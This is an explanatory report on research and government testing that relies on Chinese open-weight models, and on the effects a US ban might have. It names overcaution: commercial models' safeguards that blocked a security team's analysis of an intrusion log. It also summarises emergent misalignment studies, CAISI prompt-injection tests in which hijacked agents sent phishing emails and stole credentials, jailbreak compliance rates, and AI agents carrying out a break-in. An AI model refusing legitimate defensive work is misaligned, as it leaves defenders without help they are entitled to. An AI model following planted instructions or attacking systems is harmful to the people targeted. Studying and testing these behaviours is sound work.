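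One line of research has used both API access and open weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used OpenAI's API to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time when asked selected questions unrelated to code. The team found a weaker effect in one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

Researchers could discover emergent misalignment through an API, but they could not use one to find out what had changed inside the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect in small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). In follow-up work on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, they found a direction in the activations that accompanied the misbehaviour. Removing that direction greatly reduced the misbehaviour, even in copies trained on other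 harmful data.

The effect appeared in all three families, so the researchers could have done much of this work without a Chinese model. But the direction they found is specific to one Qwen model, and anyone who wants to check that result needs that model's weights.

### How much research uses Chinese models

Nobody appears to have counted how many safety or interpretability papers use Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi. The nearest figures cover AI research in general. Keenable's *Llama remains research's dominant open model* (2026), an unreviewed automated count, searched the titles and abstracts of 277,735 papers. Between July and late August 2026, 1.92 percent mentioned Llama, 1.30 percent Qwen and 0.88 percent Google's Gemma. Early in the year, about 1.1 percent mentioned DeepSeek. Many papers name their models only in the main text, so actual use must be much higher.

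WIRED looked at more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. More than 60 papers by US authors involved Qwen models, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). Llama was a key element in over 100 papers from Chinese institutions, so researchers in each country rely on the other's models.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, said in July 2025 that Qwen had already replaced Llama as the standard base for open research, according to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025). Keenable's count of abstracts still had Llama ahead a year later, but an abstract can mention Llama only as a comparison, and Lambert was talking about the models people build on.

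Four papers from 2026 show in more detail how researchers use the models. They came from a search for the models' names, so they can't be used to estimate what share of safety papers use Chinese models.

- *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines how a model's safety behaviour is entangled with the language it is working in.
- *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) looks inside models that miscount the letters in a word. As the title indicates, early layers encode the relevant information and later ones suppress it.
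- *Breaking Bad* (2026) audits models' safety by changing their internal activity.
- *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) scores models on child safety.

| Paper | Chinese models | American models | Needs weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *When Safety Speaks a Language* | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Yes |
| *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Gemma 2 | Yes |
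| *Breaking Bad* | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 and 3.3 | Yes |
| *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* | Qwen 3 and 3.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 3 and 4 | No, it scores answers |

All four papers also use American models, so none would have been impossible without Chinese ones. Each would have had fewer models to compare.

### Could American models replace them?

Researchers studying methods could often use American open models instead of foreign ones. Google's Gemma is even easier to study than Qwen in some ways. *When Safety Speaks a Language* had to train 60 sparse autoencoders, one for every layer of its Qwen and Llama models. For Gemma 2, it used a set covering all 42 layers that Google had already published.

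Licences used to be a bigger obstacle than they are now. In May 2025, Willison (2025) relayed Lambert's argument that without Qwen and DeepSeek, the best remaining open models were Llama and Gemma, whose licences were much more restrictive. Three months later, OpenAI released gpt-oss under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* treats the strength of gpt-oss as a sign that American open models can compete.

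But gpt-oss came in only two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Lambert says Qwen appeals to researchers partly because Alibaba releases tens of models across a wide range of sizes, while DeepSeek's are too large for most researchers to fine-tune. A range of sizes lets a student develop a method on a tiny model, then check whether it works on larger ones. Gemma also comes in several sizes and is probably the closest American substitute for this purpose.

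OLMo, from Lambert's institute, may be the best choice for studying where a model's behaviour comes from, because the institute publishes the training data as well as the weights. Qwen's training data is secret, and Willison notes that without this data, no one can be sure that an open-weight model won't put backdoors into the code it writes. Only 0.18 percent of papers mention OLMo in Keenable's latest figures, so researchers who moved to it would have less earlier work to build on.

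Chinese models are harder to replace as a check on other results. *Breaking Bad* found that model families differ sharply in how easily changes to their internal activity can steer them. A defence that works on Llama might therefore fail on Qwen, and a researcher who could no longer get Qwen might not find out. The loss would be larger if an order covered derivatives, because many of the largest American open models are versions of Chinese ones.

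Researchers also use old models for a long time. Two of the four papers in the table used Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in 2024. Deleting Qwen2.5 would do more immediate damage to interpretability research than withholding the next Qwen, because researchers have already built tools and results around Qwen2.5. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital warns that Western researchers and companies would fall behind if China stopped releasing its strongest models, although existing products would keep working. That is right for research on the newest abilities.

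No American model can replace a Chinese one when the question is about the Chinese model itself.

### What government testers do with the weights

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. It ran DeepSeek's weights on local machines instead of using the company's API, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

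In one set of tests, CAISI planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while working. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the instructions as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 also complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

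Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". A foreign government might reasonably suspect that politics influenced them, but it can download the same weights and rerun the public tests.

Having the model's files also helped CAISI in its later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the tests were not public, and using DeepSeek's API would have meant sending their questions to the company being checked. CAISI ran the model on rented cloud processors instead. DeepSeek had reported results roughly level with those of American models that were about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that the model performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

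The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights. So government testers can do useful work without public weights. But because of how the model was hosted, they could run only some of their tests, and they had to estimate its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

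Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on that benchmark, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

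One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. TechInformed confirms that Moonshot later released the weights, so the agencies can now run as many more attempts as their resources allow on a copy that won't change.

An American ban would probably spare CAISI, since officials have little reason to forbid their own tests. CAISI would lose more if Beijing kept new model weights in China. It would then have to test through the Chinese developer's API, where the developer could read the test questions and might give a known tester a more cautious version of the model.

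Popularity is a poor guide to which models testers need. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A month after its release, it had only a tenth as many Hugging Face downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same point. A hub deciding which models were worth a legal risk might well have dropped it.

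### The break-in at Hugging Face

Security teams also use open models as tools, as Hugging Face did after the intrusion in July. The attacker's AI agents entered through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. They left a log of more than 17,000 events, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

The company wanted its own AI agents to read the log. According to Fortune (2026), safeguards on two commercial models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked much of this work. With GLM-5.2, the team rebuilt the timeline and separated real damage from decoys in hours instead of days. Using this model also kept the stolen passwords in the log inside the company.

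Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It says it is not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. The advice suits a company whose business is open models, but the problem was real, and any security team that pastes attack code into a chatbot might run into it.

The incident is better evidence for open models than for Chinese ones. Hugging Face does not report trying gpt-oss or any other American open model. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), so an alternative might have been slower or made more mistakes, but it could still have been good enough. Closed-model companies could also solve much of the problem by giving defenders a less restricted version, if they vetted them before an emergency.

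Smaller organisations may struggle to follow the advice. Even at 4 bits per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 377 GB. A commenter on the disclosure said that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers could run it, which many companies could afford but most students could not.

### What a research exemption would cover

The *No Adversarial AI Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) shows how narrow a research exemption can be. Under the bill, a federal council would list AI from China and other adversaries, and agencies would have to consider removing it. An agency head could make an exception if the AI was needed for scientifically valid research, or for evaluation, training, testing or analysis. The agency head could also make exceptions for counterterrorism and critical functions, and would have to notify the White House budget office and Congress in writing of any exception.

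Only federal agencies can use this exemption. The bill doesn't restrict private research, so a professor can run Qwen on a university's computers without it. Government scientists need the exemption but can't approve it themselves. For CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, the commerce secretary would decide, and the bill sets no deadline for the decision. The Pentagon's waivers for DeepSeek work similarly.

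Hawley's decoupling bill would cover private downloads. BitDegree's *New US Bill Could Ban AI Trade with China* reports fines of up to $100 million under the bill. A law this broad would need a research exemption far more than a procurement bill does, but "research" would be hard to define. Hugging Face's log analysis, for example, used a Chinese model for urgent security work but was not research on the model.

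Even a generous exemption would not give researchers the model's files. Suppose Commerce bans Meiyu but exempts universities. A professor in Ohio looking for a backdoor may lawfully study the model, but the hub has deleted its page. The hub could keep a restricted page for exempt users, but it would have to check who they were and risk a penalty for each mistake. If the page is worth $20,000 a year, deleting it is cheaper. Re-hosting the weights would also cost much more than re-hosting Tornado Cash's code did.

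The professor could ask a colleague for a copy or download one from Singapore, if the exemption covered whoever supplied it. IEEE's trouble with Huawei reviewers shows how a university's lawyers might react in the meantime. An exemption would work much better if it named an archive, perhaps at CAISI or a national laboratory, that could keep the models and their hashes and lawfully send copies to researchers. Storage would be inexpensive. A hundred models the size of a compressed Kimi K3 would take about 140 TB, which would cost $2,800 a month at 2 cents per GB.

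### Who would still have a copy

An AI company's safety team probably already has copies of the main Chinese models and enough processors to run them, so it might not notice for weeks if the hub deleted Meiyu. But an American laboratory could use its copy only while doing so was legal. The Kaspersky order let people keep using the software they had, but an order against Meiyu might not. UK AISI, which is outside American jurisdiction, could use its copy under either kind of order.

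Students usually download a model when they need it, and useful research can require little equipment. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used only models from Hugging Face and ran its experiments on hardware with a single 48 GB graphics card. A student with a card like that could repeat the study in an afternoon or two if the files were available. If they weren't, the student would first have to find a copy on another site and work out whether to trust it.

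A student in Jakarta could lawfully download Meiyu from ModelScope, because no American rule would forbid the student from using it, while a student in Ohio might have no lawful source. But ModelScope's smaller catalogue might lack the altered versions and adapters that a published study used, and the student in Jakarta is also less likely to know someone at a wealthy laboratory who could send the files. The newsletter From the New World argues that open models let researchers in countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia adapt AI to local needs without a company's cooperation. They could still do this with models they had already saved.

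### Fewer weights, less misuse?

The argument for accepting these losses is that attackers also use public weights. Open models have also narrowed the gap with the best closed ones in cyberattacks. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the most capable models by four to five months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. It warns that this result does not predict whether open models will match more recent jumps by closed ones.

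Once a model's weights are public, the lab that released them can't watch for attacks or close attackers' accounts. Research methods can also help attackers. *Breaking Bad* acknowledges that open tools for looking inside models may have harmful uses, since the same changes that reveal a weakness can exploit it.

There is also some evidence of real harm. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. This would be stronger evidence against open weights if we knew the attacker had run DeepSeek's weights rather than paid for its API. The Hugging Face break-in weakens the case against open weights, because OpenAI's own models carried it out.

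Even if public weights increase misuse, deleting them from an American hub would not reduce it much. Deletion would stop some careless or lazy attackers, but a capable criminal could download Meiyu from Singapore. Universities would obey the order, so researchers looking for the model's flaws would be among the people most affected. Anthropic, which is very concerned about dangerous open models, still calls harmless ones a public good that benefits researchers and others.

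The misuse argument is much stronger before release, when only the lab has the weights. In August, Zhipu said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay also gives software companies time to fix flaws, especially if the lab lets outside testers use the model first. Because Zhipu is on the Entity List, an American tester might need a licence to send the company unpublished technical findings.
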